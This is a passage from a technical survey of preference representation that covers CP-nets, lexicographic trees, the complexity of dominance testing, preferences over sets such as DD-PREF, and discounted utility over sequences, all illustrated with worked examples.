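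Such statements help when the best option, which the CP-net already identifies, is unavailable. Brafman and colleagues describe a man who prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers, and who wants a red shirt if the two match and a white shirt if they don't. His best outfit is a black jacket and black trousers with a red shirt. But his only clean black jacket is velvet, his only clean black trousers are silk, and his wife forbids him to mix the fabrics, so he has to choose between a black jacket with white trousers and a white jacket with black trousers.

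The CP-net leaves four of the 28 pairs of outfits uncompared. Each of these pairs has one outfit with a black jacket and white trousers and one with a white jacket and black trousers. Adding a rule that the jacket matters more than the trousers settles three of the four. The remaining pair is a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt against a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. It stays unsettled because the outfit with the better jacket has the wrong shirt, and the rule applies only when the shirts are the same.

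Importance statements are strict, which makes them risky for attributes with many values. A traveller might accept a somewhat worse airline for a better departure time but refuse the worst airline on the list. The statement "time matters more than airline" would wrongly favour the better time even with the worst airline. Brafman and colleagues point out that merging the two attributes into one and ranking their combinations directly allows any trade-off between them but needs a longer table.

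The three statements about the torch compare only single items, so a TCP-net could also contain them. It could not contain a statement that the torch matters more than the batteries and lantern together, because Brafman and colleagues limit importance statements to pairs of attributes. They doubt that people would naturally make such statements about more than two attributes. CI-nets allow comparisons between groups, but they require every attribute to be an item that is either present or absent, and every item to be wanted.

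### Deciding at the first difference

CP-nets and TCP-nets can leave some pairs of options uncompared. A lexicographic preference tree avoids this by ranking the attributes by importance and comparing two options on the most important attribute where they differ. In *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues give the example of a woman buying a computer. She prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, colour matters more to her than the type of DVD drive, because she doesn't want to be seen with a dull black one. She prefers yellow, and she prefers a DVD writer to a reader. Among desktops, the drive matters more than the colour, and she prefers black.

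The tree has the type of computer at its root, with one branch for laptops and another for desktops. To compare two computers, one follows the tree down to the first attribute on which they differ and applies the preference there. A black desktop with a reader and a yellow desktop with a writer first differ in the drive, so the yellow one is preferred despite its colour. If every branch includes every attribute and ranks its values without ties, the tree gives a strict order on all the alternatives.

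But this certainty rules out compensation, so the buyer has to prefer the worst laptop to the best desktop, however many advantages the desktop has. For three welcome items, there are only 12 trees with one item at each point, because any of the three can be at the root and each of the root's two branches can put the remaining two in either order. The trees therefore cover 12 of the 48 strict orders in which more is better.

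The torch order is not one of them. The item at the root would have to be in all four of the best bundles, but these are the full set and the three two-item bundles, and each item is missing from one of those three. The closest tree ranks bundles first by whether they contain the batteries, then by the torch if the batteries are present and by the lantern if they are absent. It ranks 26 of the 28 pairs of bundles correctly, as many as the best additive function does, but its mistakes are worse. It puts the batteries alone, worth 2, above the lantern alone, worth 7, and above the torch and lantern together, worth 8. The CP-net for the same person ranks fewer pairs, but it ranks all of those correctly.

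Fargier and Mengin allow several attributes at the same node of a tree, with a table that ranks the combinations of their values. A tree can then represent any order, if necessary by putting all the attributes at the root, which reduces the tree to a ranked list of all the alternatives.

### What people mean by "all else equal"

People sometimes intend a preference to hold even when other attributes differ. In one of Fargier and Mengin's examples, a traveller would rather go on holiday now than next month, whichever city it is and whether the journey is by plane or by car. This preference covers pairs of holidays that differ in date, city and transport. Fargier and Mengin therefore let a statement specify which attributes are free to vary, and a lexicographic tree amounts to a list of statements in which all the less important attributes are free.

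In other cases, "all else equal" commits people to more than they intended. In the dinner example, the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup if the main course is meat. Because the wine is held fixed, the diner must also prefer fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with red wine, even though red suits only the vegetable soup. But the diner may have been imagining each soup with its proper wine, and might prefer vegetable soup with the right wine to fish soup with the wrong one. A CP-net cannot express that preference. Boutilier and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that a preference about a parent always takes priority over a preference about its child, even though nobody has stated which is more important.

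Indifference causes a sharper problem. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether their jacket is black or white but wants a shirt of the same colour. If everything else stays fixed, a black jacket with a black shirt is better than a black jacket with a white shirt, which is as good as a white jacket with a white shirt. The all-white outfit is better than a white jacket with a black shirt, which is as good as the black jacket with the black shirt, so the first outfit would have to be better than itself. Yet there is nothing odd about the person's taste, because they meant that they don't mind which jacket they wear if they can choose the shirt to match. For such cases, Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two attributes or using arrows in both directions.

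Hansson's remark about tables also allows them to differ slightly in other ways, while the formal definition requires them to be otherwise identical. Few shops stock two products that differ in exactly one attribute, so most comparisons between real products depend on chains of one-attribute comparisons, which often include products that nobody makes.

Many pairs have no chain between them. The computer scientist Wilson calls the inferences from such statements rather weak, and warns that a product recommender may be left with a huge number of options that no other option beats. Suppose a buyer wants each of ten features, and a shop sells one product for each combination of exactly five. The buyer's ten preferences eliminate none of the 252 products. The recommender then has to ask the buyer about trade-offs or make assumptions beyond what the buyer stated.

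### Two readings of an uncompared pair

When a pair is left uncompared, the person may have a preference that nobody has recorded, or may have none. Fargier and Mengin treat the preorder as incomplete knowledge about the decision maker. Booth and colleagues likewise assume that a user can always choose between two alternatives when asked. Brafman and colleagues define the preference order itself as one that may leave pairs uncompared, which allows for a person who has no preference between them.

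The statements alone cannot show which reading is right, because they produce the same preorder either way. If information is missing, one question about the two dinners in fourth place completes the diner's order. For the three welcome items, picking out one of the 48 possible strict orders takes at least six yes-or-no questions. But if the person has no preference, a forced answer may be arbitrary. A system that records it will treat it as settled and combine it with other statements to draw further conclusions, so showing both options would be safer.

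A person may also be indifferent between two options, and a small bonus can help to identify this. If a diner finds two dinners exactly equally good, adding a free coffee to one should make her choose it. If she still cannot choose, she probably was not indifferent, and either has no settled preference or needs more time to work it out.

The distinction also affects whether a division of goods counts as fair. Suppose two people divide a clock, a radio and a vase. One of them has said only that the clock matters more to her than the radio, and the radio more than the vase. She gets the clock, and the other person gets the radio and the vase, which he is known to prefer to the clock. She has not said how the clock compares with the radio and vase together. Bouveret and colleagues call such a division possibly envy-free, because the two people's preference orders can be completed so that neither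 prefers the other's share. It would be necessarily envy-free if this were true of every completion. If she has an unrecorded preference, one more question will show whether she envies him. If she has none, whether she envies him depends on how envy is defined, because she neither prefers his share nor considers her own at least as good.

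## What it costs to compute with conditional statements

In a CP-net without cycles, finding the best alternative takes one pass down the graph, with one table lookup per attribute. A hundred yes-or-no attributes allow about 10³⁰ alternatives but need only a hundred lookups. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this pass to display medical records. A physician states in advance how each part of a record should appear, depending on how other parts appear. At first the system hides a CT scan and shows an X-ray that software has divided into regions. If a reader zooms in on the scan, the system fixes that choice and repeats the pass. It then shows the plain X-ray and adds a summary of the notes.

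Comparing two given alternatives, which most papers call dominance testing, can be much harder. One has to find a chain of swaps between them, and the chain may have to change attributes on which the two alternatives agree. In the dinner example, suppose we want to know whether meat with fish soup and red wine is better than fish with fish soup and white wine. The dinners differ only in the main course and the wine. If we start from the second dinner and look for improvements, we cannot change the wine, because white suits fish soup. Changing the main course leads to the best dinner of all, which leaves nothing to improve. The chain has to change the soup and later change it back:

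1. Fish, fish soup, white wine
2. Fish, vegetable soup, white wine
3. Fish, vegetable soup, red wine
4. Meat, vegetable soup, red wine
5. Meat, fish soup, red wine

### How the graph affects comparison

The difficulty of comparison depends on the shape of the graph. The results below for acyclic graphs assume that every attribute has two values.

If each attribute has at most one parent, a simple method finds a chain without undoing any choice. It always improves the lowest attribute that can be improved, and it sets aside attributes at the bottom of the graph once they have their target values. This method produces the dinner chain above. Boutilier and colleagues prove that its running time and the length of some chains both grow with the square of n, the number of attributes. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) gives a faster algorithm whose running time is proportional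 to n, so it must reach its answer without writing out the chain.

If attributes can have several parents, improving the wrong parent first can lead to a dead end. Comparison still takes polynomial time if the number of parents has a fixed limit and the graph is a polytree, meaning that it has no loops even if you ignore the direction of the arrows. But with up to three parents per attribute, the proven bound grows as n⁹.

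The next step up allows loops but at most one directed path between any two attributes. Boutilier and colleagues prove that comparison is then NP-complete. It is in NP because, in a shortest chain, all but at most one of the changes to an attribute make a change in one of its children possible. Since there is at most one path between any two attributes, each attribute changes at most n times, so a chain of at most n² swaps can serve as a certificate. Their hardness proof uses attributes with up to six parents, and *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) reduces this to three.

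When many paths connect the same attributes, these changes can multiply. Carmel Domshlak showed in 2002 that acyclic CP-nets may require chains of length exponential in n if the number of parents has no limit. Such chains are too long to serve as short certificates, and nobody has found another kind of short certificate.

| Graph | Comparing two alternatives |
|---|---|
| At most one parent per attribute | time proportional to n |
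| Polytree with a limited number of parents | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| A polynomial number of such paths | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard; membership in NP unknown |
| Any graph, with formulas as conditions | PSPACE-complete |

*Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* lists the fifth row as an open problem, and as of late 2026 no published result appears to have settled it.

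### Swaps as actions in a plan

The last row comes from translating comparison queries into planning problems. In STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems, a state specifies which facts are true, and each action has preconditions and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Boutilier and colleagues treat each possible swap as an action, the worse alternative as the starting state, and the better one as the goal. Comparison is therefore no harder than planning, which is PSPACE-complete.

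To show that comparison is equally hard, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, translate in the opposite direction, from planning to preferences. This takes three steps:

- An action can have several effects, but a swap changes only one attribute. Making tea, for example, requires hot water, produces tea and uses up the water. The translation adds an attribute for "making tea is in progress" and splits the action into four: start, produce the tea, use up the water, finish. No other action can start in between.
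- Each of these smaller actions becomes a conditional statement, such as "while making tea, prefer having tea to not having it". The goal is then better than the starting state exactly when a plan exists.
- A CP-net must state a preference in every case, while an action applies only in some. The translation therefore gives each attribute a twin. The attribute should always match its twin, and the twin follows the original statements only while all the other pairs match. Otherwise the twin should match its attribute. Each original swap becomes two, first of the twin and then of the attribute.

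Comparison also belongs to PSPACE, because a search can guess one swap at a time and remember only the current alternative. It therefore needs little memory even if the chain is very long. For example, suppose someone has these preferences about three switches, A, B and C:

- C should be on if A and B are in the same position, and off if they are not.
- When C is on, B should be on if A is off, and off if A is on.
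- When B is on and C is off, A should be on.

If every switch is off at the start, only one improvement is possible at each step. The set of switches that are on goes through this sequence: none, C, BC, B, AB, ABC, AC, A. Proving that A alone is better than none therefore takes seven swaps, although the two alternatives differ in only one switch. This sequence is a Gray code, a list of all on-off patterns in which neighbours differ in one position. Similar statements about 20 switches produce a chain of 1,048,575 swaps.

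Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking consistency, meaning that no alternative comes out better than itself, is also PSPACE-complete. They take a planning problem in which no sequence of actions can return to an earlier state, and add one action that leads from the goal back to the start. A cycle then exists exactly when a plan does. To prevent other cycles, they attach a counter that goes up with every action. The counter needs only as many binary digits as there are facts, because a shortest plan never visits the same state twice.

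Both proofs for CP-nets use formulas to express the conditions. Each twin depends on all the other attributes, so its full table would be exponentially long. Goldsmith and colleagues leave open whether the problems remain PSPACE-complete if the number of parents has a fixed limit.

Cycles also make it harder to find the best alternative. Checking that no single swap improves a given alternative is still easy, but deciding whether there is any alternative that no single swap improves is NP-complete. Deciding whether a given alternative beats all the others is PSPACE-complete. Even without cycles, the pass down the graph may lead to a product that the shop does not stock. Even if the shop has only two products, deciding whether one rules out the other is a comparison query.

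### A map of the languages

Fargier and Mengin compare a family of languages built from conditional statements. In the most general one, a condition can be any formula, and a statement can change several attributes at once and leave others free to vary. The table shows the complexity of three queries under some of the restrictions they study. The entry for comparison in polytrees again assumes two values per attribute and a limited number of parents.

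| Language | Preorders it can express | Comparison | Are the statements consistent? | Do two descriptions give the same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General statements | all | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One attribute changed, none free | some | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | coNP-hard |
| Acyclic CP-nets | fewer | NP-hard | always | polynomial time |
| Polytree CP-nets | fewer still | polynomial time | always | polynomial time |
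| Lexicographic trees | all | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-hard |

The running time for a lexicographic tree depends on the tree's length, which can be enormous, so these trees are not always the best choice. If a person wants each of 20 items and has said nothing else, a CP-net needs 20 lines. An equivalent tree must put all 20 items at the root and describe the order on 1,048,576 bundles. A tree with fewer items at the root would rank some bundles by those items alone, whatever else the bundles contained.

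Restrictions can also make a description longer without reducing what a language can express. For example, a condition might require at least one item from each of ten pairs. A single formula can express this, but if conditions can use only "and", the same preference takes 1,024 statements, one for each way of choosing an item from every pair.

Another gap separates CP-nets from lists of simple statements. Suppose a hiker wants each of ten pieces of safety equipment, and prefers a high route to a low one only if she has all ten. This takes 21 statements:

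- ten saying that she wants each piece;
- one saying that with all ten pieces she prefers the high route;
- ten saying that without a particular piece she prefers the low route.

In a CP-net, the route has ten parents, so its table needs 1,024 rows, and 1,023 of them give the same answer. With 20 pieces of equipment, the list has 41 statements and the table has 1,048,576 rows. With n pieces, the length of the list grows in proportion to n, while the table has 2ⁿ rows.

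The gap is even larger for statements of importance. The traveller who would rather go on holiday now than next month, whatever the other attributes, needs only one statement if those attributes are free to vary. If they are not, and the only other attribute is transport, the traveller needs three:

- now rather than next month, with the same transport;
- now by plane rather than next month by car;
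- now by car rather than next month by plane.

Each further yes-or-no attribute triples the number of statements, because it can stay the same or change in either direction. With n other attributes, the single statement becomes 3ⁿ statements, which is 59,049 for ten attributes and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Chains of swaps can't shorten the list, because the traveller has not ranked any two holidays that start at the same time.

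### Preparing answers in advance

A website that helps customers configure a product has to respond while they wait. Fargier and Mengin therefore consider compiling preferences offline, which means translating them into a language that allows fast queries, even if the result is longer. An exact translation into a lexicographic tree may be too long to store, as the example with 20 items shows.

A less exact option is a tree that is consistent with every statement but also ranks pairs the statements leave uncompared. Fargier and Mengin give an algorithm that builds such a tree from the root down, choosing attributes and an order on their values that violate no statement. For general statements, deciding whether a suitable tree exists is coNP-complete if each node can hold only a fixed number of attributes. An acyclic CP-net always has a suitable tree with one attribute at each node. Such a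 tree makes every query about the dinner quick to answer. But it compares main courses first, so it puts the meat dinner in fourth place above the fish dinner, although the diner never expressed that preference.

A shop that only wants to list its products in a sensible order can do so without building the tree. It can check whether product A can come before product B without contradicting the customer's statements, which Boutilier and colleagues call an ordering query. For an acyclic CP-net, the shop looks at the attributes that differ between the products but whose ancestors all have the same values in both. If A has the better value for at least one of these attributes, the statements cannot imply that B is better, so A can come first.

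This test takes time proportional to n and always allows at least one of the two orders. When it allows only one, the shop uses that order. These choices never form a cycle, so the shop can sort m products in time proportional to nm². However, the resulting list does not show whether the customer prefers one product to the next, so the shop should not use it to decide which products to hide.

### Faster searches

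A system that needs an actual comparison can use scores to avoid searching in directions that cannot succeed. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) gives each alternative a score that rises with every improving swap. In a CP-net with yes-or-no attributes, an attribute's weight is the number of directed paths that start from it, plus one, with the total halved once for each of its ancestors. For the dinner, the weights of the main course, soup and wine are 3, 1 and ¼. Multiplying these by 4 gives whole numbers, so an alternative loses 12 points if its main course goes against the table, 4 if its soup does and 1 if its wine does.

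Improving the main course gains 12 points but may leave the soup contrary to the preference in its table, which loses 4, so the score rises by at least 8. Improving the soup adds at least 3 points, and improving the wine adds 1. A chain between two dinners with different main courses and wines must therefore raise the score by at least 9.

This is enough to show that the two dinners in fourth place are uncompared. The fish dinner loses 12 points for its main course, and the meat dinner loses 5 for its soup and wine. The difference of 7 is too small for a chain from the fish dinner to the meat dinner, and no chain can lead the other way because improvements never lower the score. In the earlier query, where the chain had to change the soup twice, the scores rule out the dead end of changing the main course first, because the resulting dinner would score higher than the target. They do not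 determine the answer to that query.

Other methods reorganise the search. In *Dominance Testing Via Model Checking*, Santhanam, Basu and Honavar translate the preferences into a graph of alternatives and use a model checker, a program that determines which states a system can reach. This lets them use existing software, but it does not remove the worst cases. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes a recursive method for acyclic CP-nets that breaks a query into queries on smaller networks. The method sometimes returns "no" after a single check.

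### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Hardness results show that no known algorithm can answer some families of queries in polynomial time, but they do not show how often such queries arise. People are unlikely to give an attribute many parents, since each yes-or-no parent doubles the length of the attribute's table. But comparison is NP-hard even when each attribute has at most three parents.

*Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* compares its scoring method with two older rules for cutting down the search. One rule uses a simpler score, and the other leaves the last attributes unchanged once they match the target. The tests measured running time and the number of alternatives visited on random acyclic CP-nets with three to ten yes-or-no attributes, using 1,000 queries for each size. The scoring method was much faster than either older rule, and its running time grew more slowly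 as attributes were added. Combining it with the rule about the last attributes was fastest on average. Adding the simpler score as well reduced the number of alternatives visited but made the search slower, because the extra checks took more time than they saved.

These problems are small, since ten yes-or-no attributes form only 1,024 alternatives, all of which a computer could search. Thirty attributes form more than a billion, and the tests do not show how the method performs at that size.

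Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, studied how far a search has to go. In fairly small CP-nets with n yes-or-no attributes, they found that the longest chains had (n + 1)²/4 swaps, rounded down. That is four swaps for three attributes, as in the dinner example, and 30 for ten. They consider their results encouraging for practical use. But the formula cannot hold for every CP-net, because Domshlak's examples need exponentially long chains. With only a few attributes, exponential growth is hard to distinguish from quadratic growth. A search that stops after this many swaps could therefore miss a chain in a larger network.

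Random tests can also mislead because of how researchers generate the networks. Allen and colleagues note that most earlier studies did not fully describe their method, and that the ones that did, including their own, produced some kinds of CP-net far more often than others. Their new generator removes this bias by making every CP-net equally likely. But people's preferences may not resemble a typical random network, so fast answers to random queries do not guarantee the same speed for real users.

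## Describing a good set by its properties

The bundles in earlier sections consisted of known items, such as a torch and batteries. A reader who sets up a personalised newspaper cannot rank bundles of tomorrow's articles, because nobody has written them yet. The organisers of a film festival cannot rank sets of films before the films arrive either, but they may already know that they want at least two comedies and no more than one old film.

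*Preferences over Sets* (Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues, 2006) proposed stating preferences about such properties of the whole set, and *Generic Preferences over Subsets of Structured Objects* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2009) developed the method further. The method requires only that all items are described by the same attributes, such as topic and length. A property compares the number of members that meet some condition with a fixed number or with another such count, as in "at least two articles on science" or "more long articles than short ones". Each property then serves as an attribute of the set, so any preference language for single alternatives can express preferences over the properties. Binshtok and colleagues use GAI models and TCP-nets, which are CP-nets with statements of importance.

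### Six articles and three properties

Suppose that six articles are available today and the newspaper has room for three.

| Article | Topic | Length | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | science | long | abroad |
| 2 | science | long | abroad |
| 3 | science | short | abroad |
| 4 | politics | long | local |
| 5 | sport | long | local |
| 6 | sport | short | abroad |

The reader stated these preferences long before seeing the articles:

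- She prefers at least two articles on science to fewer.
- If there are at least two on science, she prefers at most one long article. Otherwise, she prefers at least two long ones.
- She prefers at least one local article to none.

The three properties have eight combinations of values, but the 20 possible sets of three articles produce only five of them.

| Two or more on science? | Long articles | Any local? | Sets of articles |
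|---|---|---|---|
| yes | at most one | yes | none |
| yes | at most one | no | {1,3,6}, {2,3,6} |
| yes | two or more | yes | six sets, such as {1,2,4} |
| yes | two or more | no | {1,2,3}, {1,2,6} |
| no | two or more | yes | eight sets, such as {1,4,5} |
| no | at most one | yes | {3,4,6}, {3,5,6} |
| no | either | no | none |

The first row is the reader's ideal, but no set achieves it today. She has not said whether length or a local article matters more, so we cannot rank the second row against the third from her statements.

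### Searching through properties

One could find the best set by examining every set, but there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five films from 3,089. Binshtok and colleagues search through combinations of property values instead. They fix one property at a time, trying the preferred value first, and check whether any set has all the values fixed so far. For the newspaper, the search goes as follows:

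1. Require at least two articles on science. The first set in numerical order, {1,2,3}, meets this requirement.
2. Also require at most one long article. The search continues from {1,2,3}, and the next set that meets both requirements is {1,3,6}.
3. Also require a local article. None of the remaining sets meets all three requirements, and the search has already ruled out the earlier ones.
4. Accept having no local article. The set {1,3,6} already fits, so the search ends there.

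If the search fixes each property before those that depend on it and respects any statements of importance, the first complete combination it finds is optimal, meaning no available set is better. Here the search could also have fixed the local article before the length and returned {1,2,4}, which is also optimal.

The search can abandon some choices early. Suppose that in step 3 it has picked articles 1 and 3. It still needs a local article, but both local articles are long and it cannot add another long one. It gives up on this pair and records the pair's counts of two science articles, one long article and no local ones. When it later picks articles 2 and 3, the counts and the remaining articles are the same, so it can give up immediately. Zhang and Chomicki use a related shortcut for databases in *Preference Queries over Sets*. They merge items that are interchangeable for the stated preferences,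 as articles 1 and 2 are here.

A GAI model gives each set a number, which makes the search longer because the first complete combination found may not have the highest value. The search must continue until it has ruled out a better one. It can skip a branch if even the most favourable values still possible there would not beat the best set found so far.

### Worst cases and film festivals

Finding an optimal set is NP-hard, even if every attribute is yes-or-no and each property concerns only one attribute. Binshtok and colleagues prove this using the vertex cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. An example of that problem is a town that wants a camera at one or both ends of every street, using as few cameras as possible. The junctions where cameras can go are the items, and each street has an attribute for whether a junction lies on it. The town wants the set to include at least one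 junction on every street and, less importantly, as few junctions as possible. An optimal set therefore solves the vertex cover problem.

Even when items are described by a single attribute, such as topic, the problem is still NP-hard if a property can count items with any of three values, as in "at least one article on science, politics or sport". If each property counts only one value and no property limits the size of the whole set, the problem can be solved in time proportional to m²n, for m properties and n items. The number of science articles then does not limit the number of sports articles, so an algorithm can handle the properties one after another.

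Between these cases, the difficulty of finding an optimal set depends on the preference language. Suppose every item has a different value of the single attribute, each property counts items with either of two values, and no property limits the total size. With a TCP-net, an optimal set is easy to find, because the search only has to check whether the values fixed so far are compatible. With a GAI model, the problem is NP-hard, because the person may want as many properties as possible to hold, whichever they are. Finding the largest number of compatible conditions is hard even when it is easy to check whether all of them are compatible.

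Binshtok and colleagues tested their search on choosing five films for a festival. The table gives search times in seconds for 14 properties, using the version of the search that records dead ends and reuses earlier answers. For the second row, they altered some properties to create more conflicts.

| Preferences | 400 films | 1,000 films | 3,089 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP-net | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
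| TCP-net, more conflicts | 108 | 267 | 3,013 |
| GAI model | 19 | 161 | 1,350 |

Searching directly through sets of films was much slower. With nine properties and 20 films, the faster of two versions took 29 seconds, and with slightly more films the search did not finish within an hour. Recording dead ends helped most on difficult problems, reducing the time for 1,000 films and the conflicting preferences from about 90 minutes to under five. For easy problems, the order in which the search tries films matters more. Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues found in *Computing Optimal Subsets* that keeping this order fixed and continuing from earlier answers cut the time for the largest collection from 15 seconds to 0.34.

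These times come from an old desktop computer, so the differences between them are more informative than the times themselves. The number of conflicts affected the time far more than the number of films did. But the researchers wrote the festival's preferences themselves, so the tests do not show how often real preferences conflict this badly.

### Depth and diversity

Counting suits preferences with a clear threshold, but some people just want variety. *DD-PREF* (desJardins and Wagstaff, 2005) introduced a language for expressing that preference. The name stands for "diversity and depth preferences". Its examples include a search engine that should not return ten copies of one document and a Mars rover that can send only fifteen images to Earth.

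DD-PREF describes each item by numerical features, such as a song's length and tempo. For each feature, the user specifies three things:

- a quality function, which gives every value of the feature a score from 0 to 1;
- a desired diversity from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the items should be alike and 1 that they should be evenly spread;
- a weight from 0 to 1 for the feature's importance.

The depth of a set is the average quality of its items, with each feature weighted by its importance. To measure diversity, DD-PREF compares a feature's values with evenly spaced values that have the same minimum and maximum. For example, if three songs last 2, 3 and 10 minutes, even spacing would put the middle one at 6 minutes. The 3-minute song is 3 minutes off, which gives a squared error of 9. The largest possible squared error with the same minimum and maximum is 16, which occurs when the songs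 last 2, 2 and 10 minutes. The diversity is therefore 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44.

Wagstaff, desJardins and Eaton (2010), in *Modeling and Learning User Preferences Over Sets*, combine the two parts as follows:

score = (1 − α) × depth + α × match,

where the match is the weighted average, over all features, of 1 − (desired diversity − actual diversity)². The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of diversity relative to depth. (The 2005 paper leaves out the "1 −", which, read literally, would reward sets for missing the desired diversity.)

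To choose k items, the method builds a set greedily from each possible starting item and keeps the best set. Adding an item can lower the score, so the guarantee for greedy choices under submodular functions does not apply. But when desJardins and Wagstaff used the method to choose two to four items from 50 artificial blocks, the results were close to the best found by checking every set.

#### Learning from example sets

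Most people would find it hard to write down a quality function, so Wagstaff and colleagues infer one from sets the user has already chosen. They assume the user likes best the values that appear most often in those sets, and draw a smooth curve through the frequencies. They use the average diversity of the example sets as the desired diversity. A numerical search then finds feature weights that bring the examples' scores as close to 1 as possible. The method does not learn α, which must be set separately.

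In one test, Wagstaff and colleagues wrote preferences for four building tasks, such as making a castle or a mosaic, and used them to choose example sets of ten blocks from 100. Sets chosen using preferences learned from 40 examples shared 67% to 85% of their blocks with sets chosen using the original preferences, depending on the task, compared with 10% for random sets. Results were best with α at 0.7 or 0.8.

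The results for real music were less favourable to diversity. The task was to recover a ten-song playlist after mixing it with 40 other songs. For rock and Mozart playlists, the best α was 0, which means ranking the songs individually and taking the top ten. Diversity helped with the Christmas playlists, where the best α was 0.6. For three ordinary classical stations, α made little difference unless it was close to 1.

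Wagstaff and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of learning from frequency. If few of the available items have the value a user likes best, that value will be rare in the examples, and the method may represent it as one the user dislikes.

### Building an order from small improvements

A person can describe changes that make a set better instead of describing an ideal set. *Representing Preferences Among Sets* (Brewka, Truszczynski and Woltran, 2010) calls these changes atomic improvements and uses them to generate an order on all subsets of a given collection of items.

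One kind of improvement is a swap in a CP-net, such as adding batteries to a set that contains a torch. A ranking of items can also define improvements. Suppose someone wants three items, ranked 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1, and that a set improves whenever she adds an item or replaces one with a better item. Chains of these changes determine the order of 27 of the 28 pairs of sets, leaving only {3} and {1,2} uncompared.

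Brewka and colleagues show that their language can express the lifted orders they consider and that it generalises CP-nets for yes-or-no attributes. A person can therefore use it to state both general principles and preferences about particular items. Lifting rules alone capture the general principles, but Brewka and colleagues note that these rules can express relatively few orders.

### What a list of properties can miss

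The method of Brafman, Binshtok and their colleagues treats two sets as equally good if they have the same property values. Binshtok and colleagues mention a reader who likes articles about Britney Spears best, but would rather have one about her and one about the Spice Girls than two similar ones about her. The property "at least two articles on pop music" has the same value for both pairs. Adding an attribute for the performer would distinguish them, but two articles about different performers might still report the same concert. If every item had its own attribute value, the properties could distinguish all the sets, but they would not apply to tomorrow's articles.

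The music experiment shows how much a short list of features can leave out. Wagstaff and colleagues described each song by its date of composition, its composer's date of birth, its length and its tempo, none of which indicates whether the song has anything to do with Christmas. They then scored 1,000 random sets of songs using the preferences learned from different playlists. The scores from one station's Christmas and ordinary playlists had a correlation of 0.97, while the scores from the ordinary playlists of that station and another classical station had a correlation of only 0.94.

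DD-PREF also treats each feature separately, so it cannot express a preference for red blocks only when they are small. A counting property can express this preference because its condition can combine colour and size.

Even a single feature can have several reasonable measures of diversity. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest entropy as an alternative to evenness. Entropy depends on how many different values there are and how equally the items are divided among them. Another option is the average difference between pairs of items in the set. These measures rank the following sets of four songs in three different ways.

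| Tempos (beats per minute) | Evenness | Average difference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 bits |
| 60, 60, 180, 180 | 0.6 | 80 | 1 bit |
| 60, 70, 80, 180 | 0.44 | 62 | 2 bits |

A listener would hardly notice the differences in the first set, but it gets the highest possible evenness because DD-PREF considers only the range of tempos within the set. Wagstaff and colleagues note that the full range of possible values could be used instead, and they do not expect any one measure to suit every purpose.

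When all the values in a set are identical, the formula for evenness divides zero by zero, and DD-PREF sets the diversity to 1. As a result, if a tower should be all one colour, ten red blocks get the worst possible match for colour, while nine red blocks and a blue one get a perfect match. The diversity of identical values should be 0 instead.

Some preferences cannot be represented by any score for whole sets, whatever properties the score uses. *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard) discusses a child who is indifferent between a pony and a bicycle, and between the pony and a bicycle with a bell, but prefers the bicycle with the bell to the one without. The two indifferences would require all three presents to have the same score, but the preference for the bell requires the two bicycles to have different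 scores.

Gilbert and colleagues instead give each pair of sets a number for how strongly the child prefers one to the other. This number is the difference between the two sets' values, plus adjustments for particular comparisons. Suppose the pony and the bicycle are worth 5 each, and the bell adds 1 to the bicycle. Subtracting 1 when the bicycle with the bell is compared with the pony makes the child indifferent between those two, while the child still prefers the bicycle with the bell to the bicycle alone. Such preferences can also form cycles, so there may be no set that is at least as good as every other. Gilbert and colleagues therefore treat the comparisons as matches in a tournament and study several rules for choosing the winners.

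## Scoring a sequence by adding up its moments

The sets in earlier sections have no first or last member, so timing played no part in ranking them. In a sequence, it can matter whether a good dinner comes this week or next. Economists usually score a sequence by adding up a value for each period, much as an additive function adds up the items in a bundle, but they give later periods less weight:

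U = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + … = Σ δᵗu(xₜ).

Here xₜ is what happens in period t, u gives its value, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With weekly periods and a δ of 0.9, a dinner worth 1 today adds 0.9 to the score if it comes next week and 0.81 if the week after. The total U is called discounted utility.

With four possible outcomes in each period, this score ranks sequences of any length using only four utilities and one discount factor. These five numbers are enough because the score assumes that the value of a period doesn't depend on what happens in other periods, and that each further period of delay shrinks values by the same factor.

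### Koopmans's conditions

Nobody can observe u or δ directly, so economists have looked for conditions on preferences that guarantee such a formula. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about consumption over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption plans. In *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) gave a simpler version of his theory with two main conditions. Let a, b, c and d be single outcomes, let x and y be infinite sequences, and let (a, x) be the sequence that starts with a and continues with x.

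- Separability: (a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) exactly when (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y). If two sequences are the same from the third period on, what they share there doesn't affect the preference between them.
- Stationarity: (a, x) ≽ (a, y) exactly when x ≽ y. If two sequences start with the same outcome, dropping it and moving everything else forward by one period doesn't change the preference.

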